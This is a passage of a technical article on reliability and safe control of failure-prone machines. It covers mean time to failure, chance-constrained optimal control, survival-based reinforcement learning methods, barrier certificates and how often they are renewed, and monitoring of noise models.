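In one test, the uncontrolled system left its well after 58 units of time on average, and the target was 1,000. The first choice of $c$ gave 878. Li and colleagues then used the measured time to correct $c$, which gave 951. The first attempt fell short because the formula for $c$ leaves out the factor in front of the exponential. Correcting for this factor requires simulations, which become impractical when exits are very rare. The tests cover one model with two variables and put no limit on how hard the controller may push.

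### A task with a limit on failure

Most machines have a task to perform and must avoid failure while doing it. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* therefore minimizes a cost function for the task, such as control effort, while keeping the probability of failure before a deadline at or below a limit $\Delta$.

Each failure carries a price $\eta$, which the controller pays on leaving the safe set. The average payment is $\eta$ times the chance of failure, so the price is just another cost, and dynamic programming can minimize the total. If the resulting controller fails too often, the algorithm raises the price, and if it fails less often than allowed, the algorithm lowers it:

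$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \text{step size} \times (P_{\text{fail}} - \Delta).$$

Many earlier methods instead add up the chances of being outside the safe set at each time step, which counts a single excursion once for every step it lasts. For the lane-keeping vehicle with a margin of 4, the sum over one minute at 50 steps a second is 19%, but the chance of leaving the lane in that minute is about 6%.

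Adjusting the penalty for a crash does not always find the best controller. Suppose a robot can take a short route, which takes 10 minutes and ends in a crash 5% of the time, or a safe route, which takes 20 minutes and never ends in a crash, and that it may crash on at most 1% of trips. The short route scores better until the penalty reaches 200 minutes, after which the safe route does. No penalty gives a crash rate of exactly 1%. This method's best lower bound on travel time is 18 minutes, but a robot that always takes the same route needs 20 to stay within the limit. Optimization theorists call this difference a duality gap. The robot could close it by taking the short route on one trip in five, chosen at random.

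The paper proves that the gap is zero under three assumptions. First, the noise acts only in directions the controller can push, and control is penalized less in the noisier directions. Second, some controller keeps the chance of failure strictly below the limit. Third, the chance of failure changes with the penalty on failure without a jump like the one between the two routes. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the third assumption holds under mild conditions.

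The first assumption also allows a sampling method called path integral control. The computer simulates the system many times without any control and gives each run a weight, which is smaller when the run's total penalty, including any penalty for failure, is larger. The chance of failure under the best controller is the failed runs' share of the total weight. The computer can therefore check how likely failure would be with a given failure penalty before it works out the controller.

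*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) tests the method on three simulated robots, including a car, that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle or the outer boundary. Graphics processors can run the simulations in parallel, which makes the method fast enough to recompute the control as the robot moves.

Long missions are harder because the sample would be missing the heavily weighted runs. Without steering, the lane-keeping vehicle would stay in its lane for a minute in only about one run in 8,000, and for an hour in practically none.

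### A controller that does nothing useful

Whether maximizing survival favors a machine that stays switched off, as a common objection holds, depends on what counts as failure and on the unit of the score. Byl and Tedrake's walker earns a point only for a completed step, so it gains nothing by standing still. A robot that earned a point per second and could stand safely would get its best score by never walking.

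A controller designed to maximize the distance covered before failure, rather than the time, can still end up barely moving. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle can choose its speed and the variance of the noise is proportional to the speed. At half speed it would last about 550 hours instead of 16 minutes, and so cover about a thousand times the distance before leaving its lane. Slowing down further would increase the distance without limit.

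Adding a penalty for the task can cause the opposite problem. In the formulation with a penalty on failure, penalties stop accumulating when the system fails. If each minute of operation adds a large penalty and failure adds none, crashing immediately may minimize the total. The limit on the probability of failure prevents this. But if the limit affects the solution, the best controller fails with exactly the permitted probability, so designers should choose a limit they would accept as the actual probability of failure.

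The objection is much weaker for the lane-keeping vehicle once it has a trip to complete. Suppose the trip takes 20 minutes at full speed. At that speed, the vehicle would leave its lane on 72% of trips. If it may leave its lane on at most 1% of trips, the fastest allowed constant speed is about 58% of full speed, and the trip takes 34 minutes. With a limit of 0.01%, the trip takes 47 minutes.

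## Reinforcement learning with survival as the objective

Solving the Bellman equation for the MTTF requires the probability of every possible next state after every action. Reinforcement learning works without these probabilities. A program tries actions, records what happens and gradually changes its controller, or policy, to earn a higher score. When the goal is to maximize the MTTF, the program again earns one point per step until the system fails.

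According to the Bellman equation, the value of a state is one point plus the average value of the next state. The program cannot calculate this average, but every step it takes is a random sample from it. After a step from state $i$ to state $j$, it moves its estimate $V_i$ a little toward the value that this step suggests:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \text{step size} \times (1 + \gamma V_j - V_i),$$

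where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V_j$ is zero if the step ended in failure. Over many steps the corrections average out to the right values. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network called the critic stores the estimates.

Only failures make one state worth less than another, and the program is slow to learn which earlier states lead to them. The first fall lowers the estimated value of only the state just before it. The estimate for the state before that drops only when the program passes through it again or replays its record of the fall. If a robot always falls three steps after a bad stumble, the program may need several falls or replays before it learns to avoid the stumble.

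### The discount factor as a failure rate

Suppose that a policy fails with a constant chance $p$ at each step. Discounting multiplies the point earned after $k$ steps by $\gamma^k$, so the average score is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (1-p)^k = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

Discounting acts like ending the mission after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so a discount factor of 0.99 adds a 1% chance of failure per step that no policy can reduce. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) takes this equivalence from a textbook by Puterman, and warns that a constant $\gamma$ may be inaccurate when the real chance of the run ending depends on the state or the action, as it usually does for a machine that can fail. In continuous time, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) gives the equivalent failure rate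 as $-\ln\gamma$, which is 0.01005 per step for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The added failures hide the real ones when the real ones are much rarer:

| Real failure chance per step | MTTF in steps | Score with γ = 0.99 | Score with γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 90.99 | 999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 99.990 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 99.99999 | 999,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, making the system a thousand times safer raises the score from about 91 to 99.99. Making it another thousand times safer raises the score by only 0.01%. The safest policy still has the highest score, so a perfect optimizer would find it, but a critic with an error of even 0.1% cannot reliably distinguish the last two rows. Neural networks usually calculate with 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.000008 apart near 100. The score in the bottom row is 0.00001 below the maximum, so a policy much safer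 than the one in that row would get the same stored score as one that never fails.

A higher discount factor makes the difference visible but learning harder. Each estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, so an error of $\varepsilon$ that recurs in the same direction at every step can add up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. That is 100 times $\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a million times $\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.999999$.

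Scoring only the failures solves the rounding problem. If each failure scores one point and nothing else counts, the average discounted score is about 10⁻⁴ in the middle row and 10⁻⁷ in the bottom row, which a computer can easily store as different numbers. The program still has to encounter enough failures to learn these values.

A designer who is unsure of the failure rate could discount by a survival curve averaged over a range of possible rates, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) does. In the simplest case the average is $\beta/(\beta+t)$, the same formula that Littlewood and Strigini's argument gives for a system that has run for $\beta$ hours without failure. If the average rate is 0.01 per step, then $\beta$ is 100, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 9% of its value, compared with 0.004% under a discount factor of 0.99.

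### A learned lower bound on the time to failure

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues train a safety filter that keeps a robot from failing while it learns a task. Their program, Dyna-SAuR, first trains seven neural networks on recorded data to predict the robot's next state. Where the networks disagree, there are too few data to trust the prediction. The program then uses the networks to simulate runs, from which the filter learns which actions to forbid in each state. Entering an untrusted region counts as a failure. Next, the program trains the controller with the filter switched on, collects new data and retrains the networks. As the trusted region grows, the filter forbids fewer actions.

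The filter earns one point for each safe step and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ points on failure, which is 100 points for their discount factor of 0.99. A run with $T$ safe steps therefore scores

$$\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1-2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $Q$ is the average score, this rearranges to

$$E[\gamma^T] = \frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}.$$

To get from here to the mean time to failure, Eisele and colleagues use Jensen's inequality. As $T$ grows, the curve $\gamma^T$ falls steeply at first and then flattens. For a curve of this shape, the average height is never below the height at the average $T$. For example, if half the runs fail at once and half last 200 steps, the average of $0.99^T$ is 0.57, while $0.99^{100}$ is only 0.37. So $E[\gamma^T] \ge \gamma^{E[T]}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln\gamma$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality,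 gives

$$E[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\ln\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)Q}{2}\right).$$

The bound is correct but very loose for reliable systems. For a constant failure chance and an exact $Q$, it gives:

| Real MTTF in steps | Lower bound with γ = 0.99 | Lower bound with γ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 239 | 998 |
| 1 million | 916 | 693,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,604 | 6.9 million |

$Q$ alone cannot give a better bound. A system that always fails after about 916 steps has the same $Q$, 99.98, as one that fails with probability one in a million at each step. On a 1,000-step mission, the first would never succeed and the second would succeed 99.9% of the time.

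The bound also requires an exact $Q$, but the program only has the critic's estimate. If the true $Q$ is 99.98, an overestimate of 0.02 raises it to 100, and the formula then gives an infinite lifetime. So for a reliable system, the critic's error would have to be well below 0.02% for the bound to be useful. Eisele and colleagues use the score mainly to train the filter, which needs only a rough ranking of actions.

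Dyna-SAuR was tested on two simulated machines. One is a cart that must balance a pole while moving to a point near the end of its track. The other is a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, which fails if its body gets too low or too high or leans too far. In each of ten training runs, the cart failed at most once. On both machines, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than each of three other methods. One of these learns a filter without a learned model, and another uses a learned model without a filter, so the improvement seems to need both. The method without a filter or any other safety mechanism performed the tasks best.

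These counts leave out failures in the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of this data and the walker 4 million, as many as 100 of the program's later training rounds. The other methods got a warm-up of the same length whose failures were also left out, so the comparison between methods is fair. But training the walker could take many more failures in total than the reported number.

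Changing the discount factor to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference to the cart's score or its failures. Each run stopped after 500 steps, so the test provides little evidence about failures that happen once in a million steps.

### Learning from one-bit failure signals

The critic can also learn survival directly, without building each estimate from the estimate for the next state. The program picks a recorded state, draws a random number of steps $H$, and labels the state 1 if the robot was still working $H$ steps later and 0 if not. A network trained to predict these labels learns the probability of survival. The only safety information it needs is whether a run ended in failure.

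*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses survival as the objective to fix a problem in contrastive reinforcement learning, which teaches robots to reach goals without a hand-written score. A network learns to distinguish the states that followed an action from states that followed other actions. The robot then chooses actions that make the goal a likely later state. No states follow a failure, but the usual method gives every run the same total weight, however short. It therefore rates a robot that reaches its goal and immediately falls as highly as one that stays there.

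Li and colleagues call the missing quantity the survival mass $Z$. It is the chance that the robot is still working after $H$ steps, where $H$ is $h$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$. With their discount factor of 0.99, $H$ averages 100 steps. The value of an action then splits into two factors:

$$\text{value} = Z \times P(\text{at the goal after } H \text{ steps} \mid \text{no failure by then}).$$

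The usual method learns only the second factor, and learns it inaccurately because short runs count too much. Their method, Safe-CRL, weights each run by $1-\gamma^L$, where $L$ is the number of steps before failure, so a run of 10 steps gets a weight of 0.10 and a run of 500 steps gets 0.99. When Safe-CRL chooses actions, it also adds the logarithm of the estimated $Z$ to each action's score.

They compared Safe-CRL with the usual method on 12 simulated tasks, with runs of at most 1,000 steps. To make falls more likely, they made the floor slippery for the walking robots and weakened the humanoid's motors. The table shows four of the tasks, with the usual method's result first:

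| Task | Steps survived | Steps at the goal | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal (four-legged robot) | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | 300 → 768 | 122 → 371 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 146 → 386 | 22 → 266 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 31% → 67% |

Safe-CRL survived longer and spent more time at the goal in all 12 tasks, but in five of them fewer runs reached the goal. Most of the gain came from adding the logarithm of $Z$. In a smaller test on Humanoid Goal, adding the logarithm alone raised the time at the goal from 14 to 289 steps, while the weighting alone raised it to 28.

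The 1,000-step limit makes the improvement look smaller than it is. If the failure rate is constant, the Ant Goal figures imply an MTTF of about 480 steps for the usual method and about 5,000 for Safe-CRL, a tenfold gain instead of a twofold one. At 50 steps a second, however, 5,000 steps take less than two minutes.

The method also gives less incentive to avoid failure as failures become rarer. Cutting the failure chance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ per step raises the logarithm of $Z$ from −0.095 to −0.0001, so further reductions can add at most 0.0001 in total to the action's score.

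The survival estimates can also be too high, because Safe-CRL counts the robot as having survived if the chosen horizon extends beyond the end of a run that did not fail. From step 950 of a 1,000-step run, this happens 60% of the time. Li and colleagues show that the estimated $Z$ rose and fell with survival time during training on the humanoid tasks. This suggests that the estimate is useful for learning, but does not show that the probabilities are right. They also tried estimating $Z$ step by step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and got much worse results on two of four tasks.

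### Survival or a limit on total cost

The usual approach to safe reinforcement learning is to maximize reward while keeping the average total cost of a run below a limit. Breaking a rule adds to this cost. For example, a robot might be charged one point for each step it spends in a forbidden area.

A policy that fails rarely but totally can meet such a limit. Suppose that a run lasts 1,000 steps, each step in the forbidden area adds one point, and the limit is an average of 25 points per run. One policy clips the edge of the area for 25 steps in every run. Another stays out in 39 runs out of 40, but in the remaining run drives in and never leaves, which adds 1,000 points. Both average 25 points and meet the limit, but which one is safer depends on what destroys the robot. If any entry does, the first policy loses the robot in every run and the second in one run out of 40. If only a long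 stay does, the first policy never loses it, while the second still loses it in one run out of 40. Eisele and colleagues similarly criticize limits on expected cost as inadequate where a single collision can be catastrophic.

If a failure costs one point and ends the run, the average total cost equals the chance of failure, and the objection no longer applies. But many algorithms discount the cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that falls at step 1,000 in every run has an average cost of 0.00004, so it meets a limit of 0.0001.

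*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses survival instead of total cost. It converts each violation of size $c$ into a probability $1-e^{-\lambda c}$ of a virtual failure that would end the run. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a violation of size 1 has an 18% chance of causing this failure. The simulation itself continues, but the method multiplies both the reward for that step and the discount factor by $e^{-\lambda c}$, so a violation reduces the value of everything that comes after it.

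They then require the chance of surviving to a random time to be at least $\rho$. As in the earlier method that penalizes failure, a multiplier enforces the limit, but here it adds a bonus $\eta$ to the reward at every step before a virtual failure. This adds $\eta$ times the survival probability to the average score. One multiplier is enough for any number of rules, because all violations reduce the same survival probability. If the reward is already "one minus effort", the one works as a bonus and the program may not need a multiplier.

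Policies with the same average cost can have different survival probabilities, and policies with the same survival probability can have different average costs. Ignoring discounting, the policy that clips the edge in every run has a survival probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, while the policy with the rare disaster has 97.5%. If the disaster lasted 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, the survival probability would still be 97.5%, but the average cost would rise from 25 to 250. Milosevic and colleagues prove in general that a fixed survival probability puts no limit on the expected cost. If the total cost follows an exponential distribution, however, an average cost of $d$ always corresponds to a survival probability of $1/(1+\lambda d)$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a cost limit of 25 is then the same as a minimum survival probability of one in six.

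The two methods were tested on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with a limit on total cost. Both greatly reduced violations compared with an unconstrained method. On the task CarButton, where the cost distribution does not fit the formula, one of the methods either exceeded the cost limit or earned very little reward. On PointGoal, neither method met the limit after a million steps, but one did after three million, with a cost of 23.3 against the limit of 25. That cost varied by 11.4 between training runs, so the result is only weak evidence that the method meets the limit.

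Milosevic and colleagues mainly apply their method to a simulated human body whose muscles the program controls, with limits on walking speed, foot force, joint strain and muscle use. On models with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, the method matched human walking about as well as an existing specialized method, scoring 75.9%, 70.1% and 62.9% against 75.8%, 69.3% and 64.6%. On the largest model, it reached its best score after 21 million training steps instead of 90 million. The limits describe how a healthy person walks, and the program breaks them constantly while learning, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures. Milosevic and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that any particular action or state is safe.

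### How many failures learning takes

All these methods learn a failure rate from failures. If the chance of failure is one in a million per step, an estimate within 10% requires 100 failures, which take about 100 million steps to observe. Milosevic and colleagues trained their walking models for that many steps, but the policy changes throughout training, so most of the failures come from earlier versions of it.

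Their tests of the trained walking policies were much shorter, with ten runs of at most 25 seconds each. By the rule of three, even ten runs without a fall would be consistent with up to 43 falls an hour. Li and colleagues tested each policy on 128 runs of at most 1,000 steps. Even with no failures, that would show only that the MTTF is above about 43,000 steps. Such tests can compare methods that fail often, but they cannot show that a failure rate is low.

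A simulator can easily provide failures to learn from. Eisele and colleagues start 30% of the filter's practice runs for the cart, and 45% for the walker, from states shortly before an earlier failure. Both machines failed more often without this and a similar emphasis on successful runs. But a program trained in a simulator learns the simulator's failure rate, which may differ from the real machine's. Practice on a real machine is expensive, and it is impossible if the machine cannot recover from its first failure.

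A learned critic also tends to overestimate the value of the actions the policy chooses, because the policy picks the actions with the highest estimates, and these are disproportionately overestimates. Eisele and colleagues reduce this effect by training two critics and using the lower estimate, but the lower estimate can still exceed the true value.

Engineers can still use a critic to look for a barrier certificate, since the best certificate comes from the exact expected lifetimes. They would then have to use a model of the motion and the noise to check the growth condition in every safe state, including states the program never visited.

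## Choosing the period a certificate covers, and renewing it

A barrier certificate limits the chance of failure over a certain number of steps, and someone has to choose that number. "99.9% safe" means nothing until the period is known. The table shows what it implies for a machine with a constant failure rate that runs day and night:

| Period the 99.9% covers | Mean time to failure | Chance of lasting ten years |
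|---|---|---|
| One step of a fiftieth of a second | 20 seconds | practically zero |
| One 8-hour shift | 11 months | 2 in 100,000 |
| One year | 1,000 years | 99% |
| Ten years | 10,000 years | 99.9% |

Published targets often don't state the period they cover. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026), on planning spacecraft flights, gives 99.9% as an example target for the probability of meeting a constraint, such as avoiding an obstacle. This figure applies to each constraint separately, so if a flight plan had 100 such constraints, the chance of meeting all of them might be as low as 90%.

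### Ten years of 8-hour shifts

Suppose engineers certify that a machine has at most a 0.1% chance of failing during an 8-hour shift, and renew the certificate three times a day for ten years. That makes 10,950 shifts, so the guaranteed chance of no failure is only

$$0.999^{10{,}950} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about 2 in 100,000. The certificate sets a maximum, so the machine may do much better. But if it only just meets the limit, and someone restarts it after every failure, it will fail about 11 times in ten years.

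For a 99% chance of no failure in ten years, the limit $p$ on the probability of failure per shift has to satisfy $(1-p)^{10{,}950} = 0.99$. This gives $p = 9.2 \times 10^{-7}$, about 9 in 10 million, which is more than a thousand times stricter than a limit of 0.1%.

The calculation requires each certificate to hold for a machine that is still working, whatever happened to it before, but the shifts need not be independent. If a certificate limits only the average chance of failure over all the ways earlier shifts could have gone, engineers have to add up the risks of the individual shifts instead, which gives almost the same answer here.

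### One budget for a whole mission

When a mission has a known end, engineers can set a single limit for all of it. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, require that the system stay in the safe set at every one of $N$ steps with probability at least $S$. Most controllers of this kind limit the risk at each step separately. To guarantee $S$ that way, the chance of being outside the safe set at any one step must be at most

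$$\frac{1-S}{N}.$$

For a 99% chance of safety over an 8-hour shift at 50 steps a second, dividing the 1% allowed risk equally among the 1.44 million steps gives about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per step. This rule is stricter than necessary because it counts a long excursion outside the safe set again at every step it lasts.

Readers have to check which period a paper's limit on the probability of failure covers. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, avoid the common term "joint chance constraint" because some authors use it for a single step, others for the whole mission, and others for the shorter period over which a controller plans.

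A mission-wide limit that holds at the start may not hold later. Suppose a drone has a 99% chance of completing its flight. Halfway through, 98% of such drones are in calm air and have a 99.8% chance of finishing, while 2% have drifted into gusts and have a 60% chance. The average is still 99%. But a controller required to have a 99% chance of finishing from every state would have no plan that meets the requirement for the drones in the gusts.

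The 2021 paper solves this by comparing each new plan with the old one. At step $k$, the controller calculates the chance that the old plan would succeed from the present state, and accepts a new plan only if its chance is at least $\gamma_k$ times as high, where $\gamma_k$ is at most 1. The old plan always passes this test, so the controller never runs out of acceptable plans. If the first plan succeeds with probability $S_0$, the whole mission succeeds with probability at least

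$$S_0 \times \gamma_1 \times \gamma_2 \times \dots \times \gamma_{N-1}.$$

The factors are a risk budget. Each one below 1 lets the controller give up a little safety for a cheaper plan.

Wang and Gros tested this on a simulated system with two state variables and a mission of 11 steps. With $S_0 = 0.98$ and ten factors of 0.99, the guaranteed chance of success was 88.6%. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded, so failures were about 95 times rarer than the guarantee allowed, mainly because each plan had to succeed under every disturbance in a large random sample. By their formula, the first plan needs about 2,500 samples, and limiting failures to one in a million missions would take about 50 million.

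The budget also has to suit the number of steps. With a factor of 0.99 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe through a 1,000-step mission would be about 4 in 100,000.

Finding the best controller is harder under a mission-wide limit than under a limit for each step. Dynamic programming builds up a total step by step, but the chance of surviving a whole mission is not a sum of chances for each step. Dynamic programming can handle a fixed penalty per failure, like the one the earlier method adjusted until the failure rate was right. The 2022 paper proves that an exact solution also exists for the limit itself, but the controller must keep track of a whole function as well as the system's state, which makes the calculation far more demanding.

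### A window that moves with the system

Many machines have no fixed end to their mission. Their engineers can use a rolling window and require at every moment that the machine be likely to stay safe for the next $H$ hours.

Let $F(x, H)$ be the chance of staying safe for a time $H$ from state $x$. To last for $H$ plus a short extra time, the system has to get through the extra time first and then last for $H$ from wherever it lands. For the lane-keeping vehicle, this gives

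$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial H} = -\theta x\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x^2},$$

with $F = 1$ inside the lane when $H$ is zero, and $F = 0$ at the edges. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Control in the Presence of Stochastic Uncertainties*, derive equations of this kind for general systems, and also for the time a system takes to return to the safe set. Their solutions are exact, unlike the bounds from barrier certificates.

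Wang, Chern and Nakahira (2024), in *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems*, train a neural network both to match simulated data and to satisfy the equation, which avoids the computation that large grids and long simulations require. The network can then estimate long-term risk from short runs with few failures. Because it relies on the equation to extend the data, any error in the noise model carries over to the long-term estimate.

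Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, use $F$ to control the system from moment to moment. If $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable chance of failure within the window, each command has to satisfy

$$\text{average rate of change of } F \;\ge\; \alpha\,(1-\varepsilon-F),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the controller may let $F$ fall slowly while it is 0.95. At 0.9 it must stop the fall, and at 0.85 it must raise $F$. The controller looks only at the present moment, but because $F$ already contains the long-term risk, it will avoid a state that is safe now and leads to failure later. It can look up $F$ from a calculation made in advance, so each decision is quick.

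The first test used a one-variable system that fails when the variable drops below 1, with a window of 10 units of time and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The new controller kept the average of $F$ near 0.9. Three other methods, which limit only the immediate risk, did not, at least with the settings used. In a second test, the controller lost its influence whenever the variable fell to 1.5, and the system then drifted out of the safe set. The average of $F$ reached zero with the other methods. With the new controller it stayed near 0.8, which is much better but still below the target.

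Wang and colleagues prove that the average of $F$ stays above $1-\varepsilon$ at all times if the controller can always satisfy the condition. But the condition cannot hold outside the safe set, because $F$ is zero there and no command can raise it immediately. If a failure destroys the machine, the average of $F$ over all copies must fall as failures accumulate. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee 90% safety in every future window for a machine that is certain to fail eventually.

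Risk builds up over successive windows even if each one starts with a 90% chance of success. The guaranteed chance of surviving ten windows in a row is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, and the guaranteed mean time to failure is nine windows.

### A budget that shrinks

Engineers can keep the total risk finite over unlimited time by allowing less in each period. If the total budget is $\delta$, one choice for period $k$ is

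$$\delta_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The sum of $1/k^2$ over all whole numbers is $\pi^2/6$, so these amounts add up to exactly $\delta$. The table applies a total of 1% to the lane-keeping vehicle in 8-hour shifts. The last column gives the margin that the vehicle needs according to the earlier formula, in multiples of its typical wobble:

| Shift | Allowed chance of failure | Margin needed |
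|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 |
| 10,950 (ten years) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.5 |

With an equal share for each shift over ten years, the vehicle would need a margin of 7.2 throughout. The shrinking budget allocates 94% of the total to the first ten shifts and is stricter than equal shares from the 82nd shift onward. Equal shares are therefore better when the machine's working life is known.

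In theory, the margin grows slowly because the time to failure rises steeply with it. But the vehicle has to gain the extra margin through changes such as a wider lane or a lower speed, and it cannot do so indefinitely. The noise model also has to be accurate for increasingly rare events.

### Reducing unlimited time to a finite period

For some systems the risk shrinks without any such effort. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* splits the chance of ever failing into two parts:

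$$P(\text{ever failing}) \le P(\text{failing before } T) + P(\text{failing after } T).$$

If the second part falls exponentially as $T$ grows, engineers can choose a $T$ large enough to make it negligible and then analyze only the period before $T$.

One of the paper's examples is a shrinking population $X$ that starts at 1 and counts as unsafe if it reaches 2. It follows

$$dX = -X\,dt + \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}X\,dW.$$

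A simple certificate for this system is $X^2$, whose average falls as $e^{-1.5t}$. Since $X^2$ never grows on average, the chance that it reaches 4 at any time after $T$ is at most its average at $T$ divided by 4, which is $e^{-1.5T}/4$. For $T = 6$, this bound is about 3 in 100,000. The exact chance that $X$ ever reaches 2 is 1 in 32, so almost all of the risk comes before $T = 6$.

In another example, with two variables, the paper's method gives a limit of 19.6% for the first 6 units of time, plus a small amount for all later time. An older certificate for unlimited time gave 26.5%.

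The reduction works here because the noise is proportional to $X$ and dies away as the population shrinks. The lane-keeping vehicle does not meet this condition because the noise is as strong in the center of its lane as anywhere else, so its chance of failing after $T$ is 100% for every $T$. The practical way to make the period finite for such a machine is to retire or rebuild it after a set time.

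### What to check at each renewal

A renewed certificate starts from the system's current state, which may be worse than the state the first one started from. In the bound $B(x_0) + cN$, the term $B(x_0)$ grows as the system gets closer to the edge. For the vehicle with a margin of 8 and the exponential certificate, the bound for an 8-hour shift is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ if the vehicle starts at the center of the lane. If it is 6 wobbles from the center at renewal, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and at 7 wobbles it is 1.3 × 10⁻³.

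To keep the risk within 9 in 10 million per shift, the vehicle has to be within about 5.7 standard deviations of the center when the certificate is renewed. It should be farther out only about one 80-millionth of the time, so if it is farther out at renewal, the cause is probably a fault or a wrong noise model.

The noise model must also remain correct. A worn tire or a new road surface can make it wrong, and the error stays hidden until the next check, like a latent failure. Repeating an ordinary statistical test at every renewal works badly, because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would give about 550 false alarms in 10,950 renewals.

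A monitor that is valid at any time avoids this. Let $z_i$ be the disturbance in step $i$, divided by the standard deviation that the designer assumed. Start with $M = 1$, and after each step multiply $M$ by

$$\frac{1}{1.1}\,e^{0.0868\,z_i^2}.$$

This factor is the likelihood of the disturbance under noise that is 10% stronger, divided by its likelihood under the assumed noise. If the assumed model is right, the factor averages exactly 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that $M$ ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often anyone checks it. If the noise is 10% stronger from the start, $M$ typically passes 1,000 after about 700 steps, or 14 seconds.

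The monitor is slow to detect a change that happens later. While the model is correct, $M$ usually shrinks, and after one day it is so small that a 10% rise in the noise would take another 21 hours to detect. Engineers can restart the monitor every ten minutes and raise the threshold from 1,000 to 53 million. The chance of any false alarm in ten years is then at most 1%, and the monitor usually detects a 10% rise within 11 minutes.

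This kind of monitoring checks ordinary disturbances, not rare ones. $M$ would show no sign beforehand of a gust that throws the vehicle out of its lane once in 630 years. $M$ also does not detect noise that keeps its strength but repeats in the same direction from step to step, because the formula uses only the size of each disturbance.

Operating without a failure so far is weak evidence of a low failure rate. A machine with a 0.1% chance of failure per shift has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 shifts. By the rule of three, ten years without a failure shows only that the chance is below about 0.03% per shift, which is 300 times the limit for 99% safety over ten years. Supporting that limit would take about 3,000 years without a failure, so the absence of failures since the last renewal does not justify relaxing the margin.

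The rule of three is safe to check repeatedly, as long as the count starts with the machine's first hour. After $T$ hours without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of $3/T$ on the failure rate. If the true rate is $\lambda$, this bound is wrong only if the machine lasts beyond $3/\lambda$ hours, which has a 5% chance. The 5% limit no longer holds if someone restarts the count after every failure, because a long enough series of attempts will include an unusually long failure-free run.

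### When a certificate cannot be renewed

The response to a failed renewal depends on why it failed. If the system is in a bad state but the model still fits, the old certificate remains valid until it expires. Engineers can leave time to react by overlapping the periods, for example by certifying 16 hours and renewing every 8 hours. For the vehicle with a margin of 8, the longer period raises the bound on the chance of failure only from 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Wang and Gros's controller similarly keeps its old plan when it cannot find a better one.

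If the monitor finds that the noise has changed, the old certificate is no longer valid, because it assumed the old noise. The system then needs a fallback that works under stronger noise, such as a lower speed. The fallback needs its own certificate, calculated in advance for the worst noise the designers are willing to consider.

Stopping is often the simplest fallback, but it has its own risk. Suppose the vehicle pulls over whenever a renewal fails, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes an accident. With one false alarm a month, it would stop 120 times in ten years, and these stops would carry a 1.2% chance of an accident, more than the whole budget of 1%. A more sensitive monitor can therefore make the system less safe overall.

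Some systems cannot stop when a certificate expires. An airplane over an ocean needs hours to reach a runway, so a certificate that expires mid-flight is of little use. Engineers would have to certify the whole flight before takeoff, including the time to reach the farthest alternative airport.

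## Failures that can be repaired and failures that cannot

Several earlier calculations assumed that someone restarts the machine after every failure. That is reasonable for a robot that falls over in a laboratory but not for an airliner that crashes. Without a restart, some of the usual measures are no longer meaningful.

### Repair time and availability

For a system that returns to service, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time from one failure to the next. It is the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

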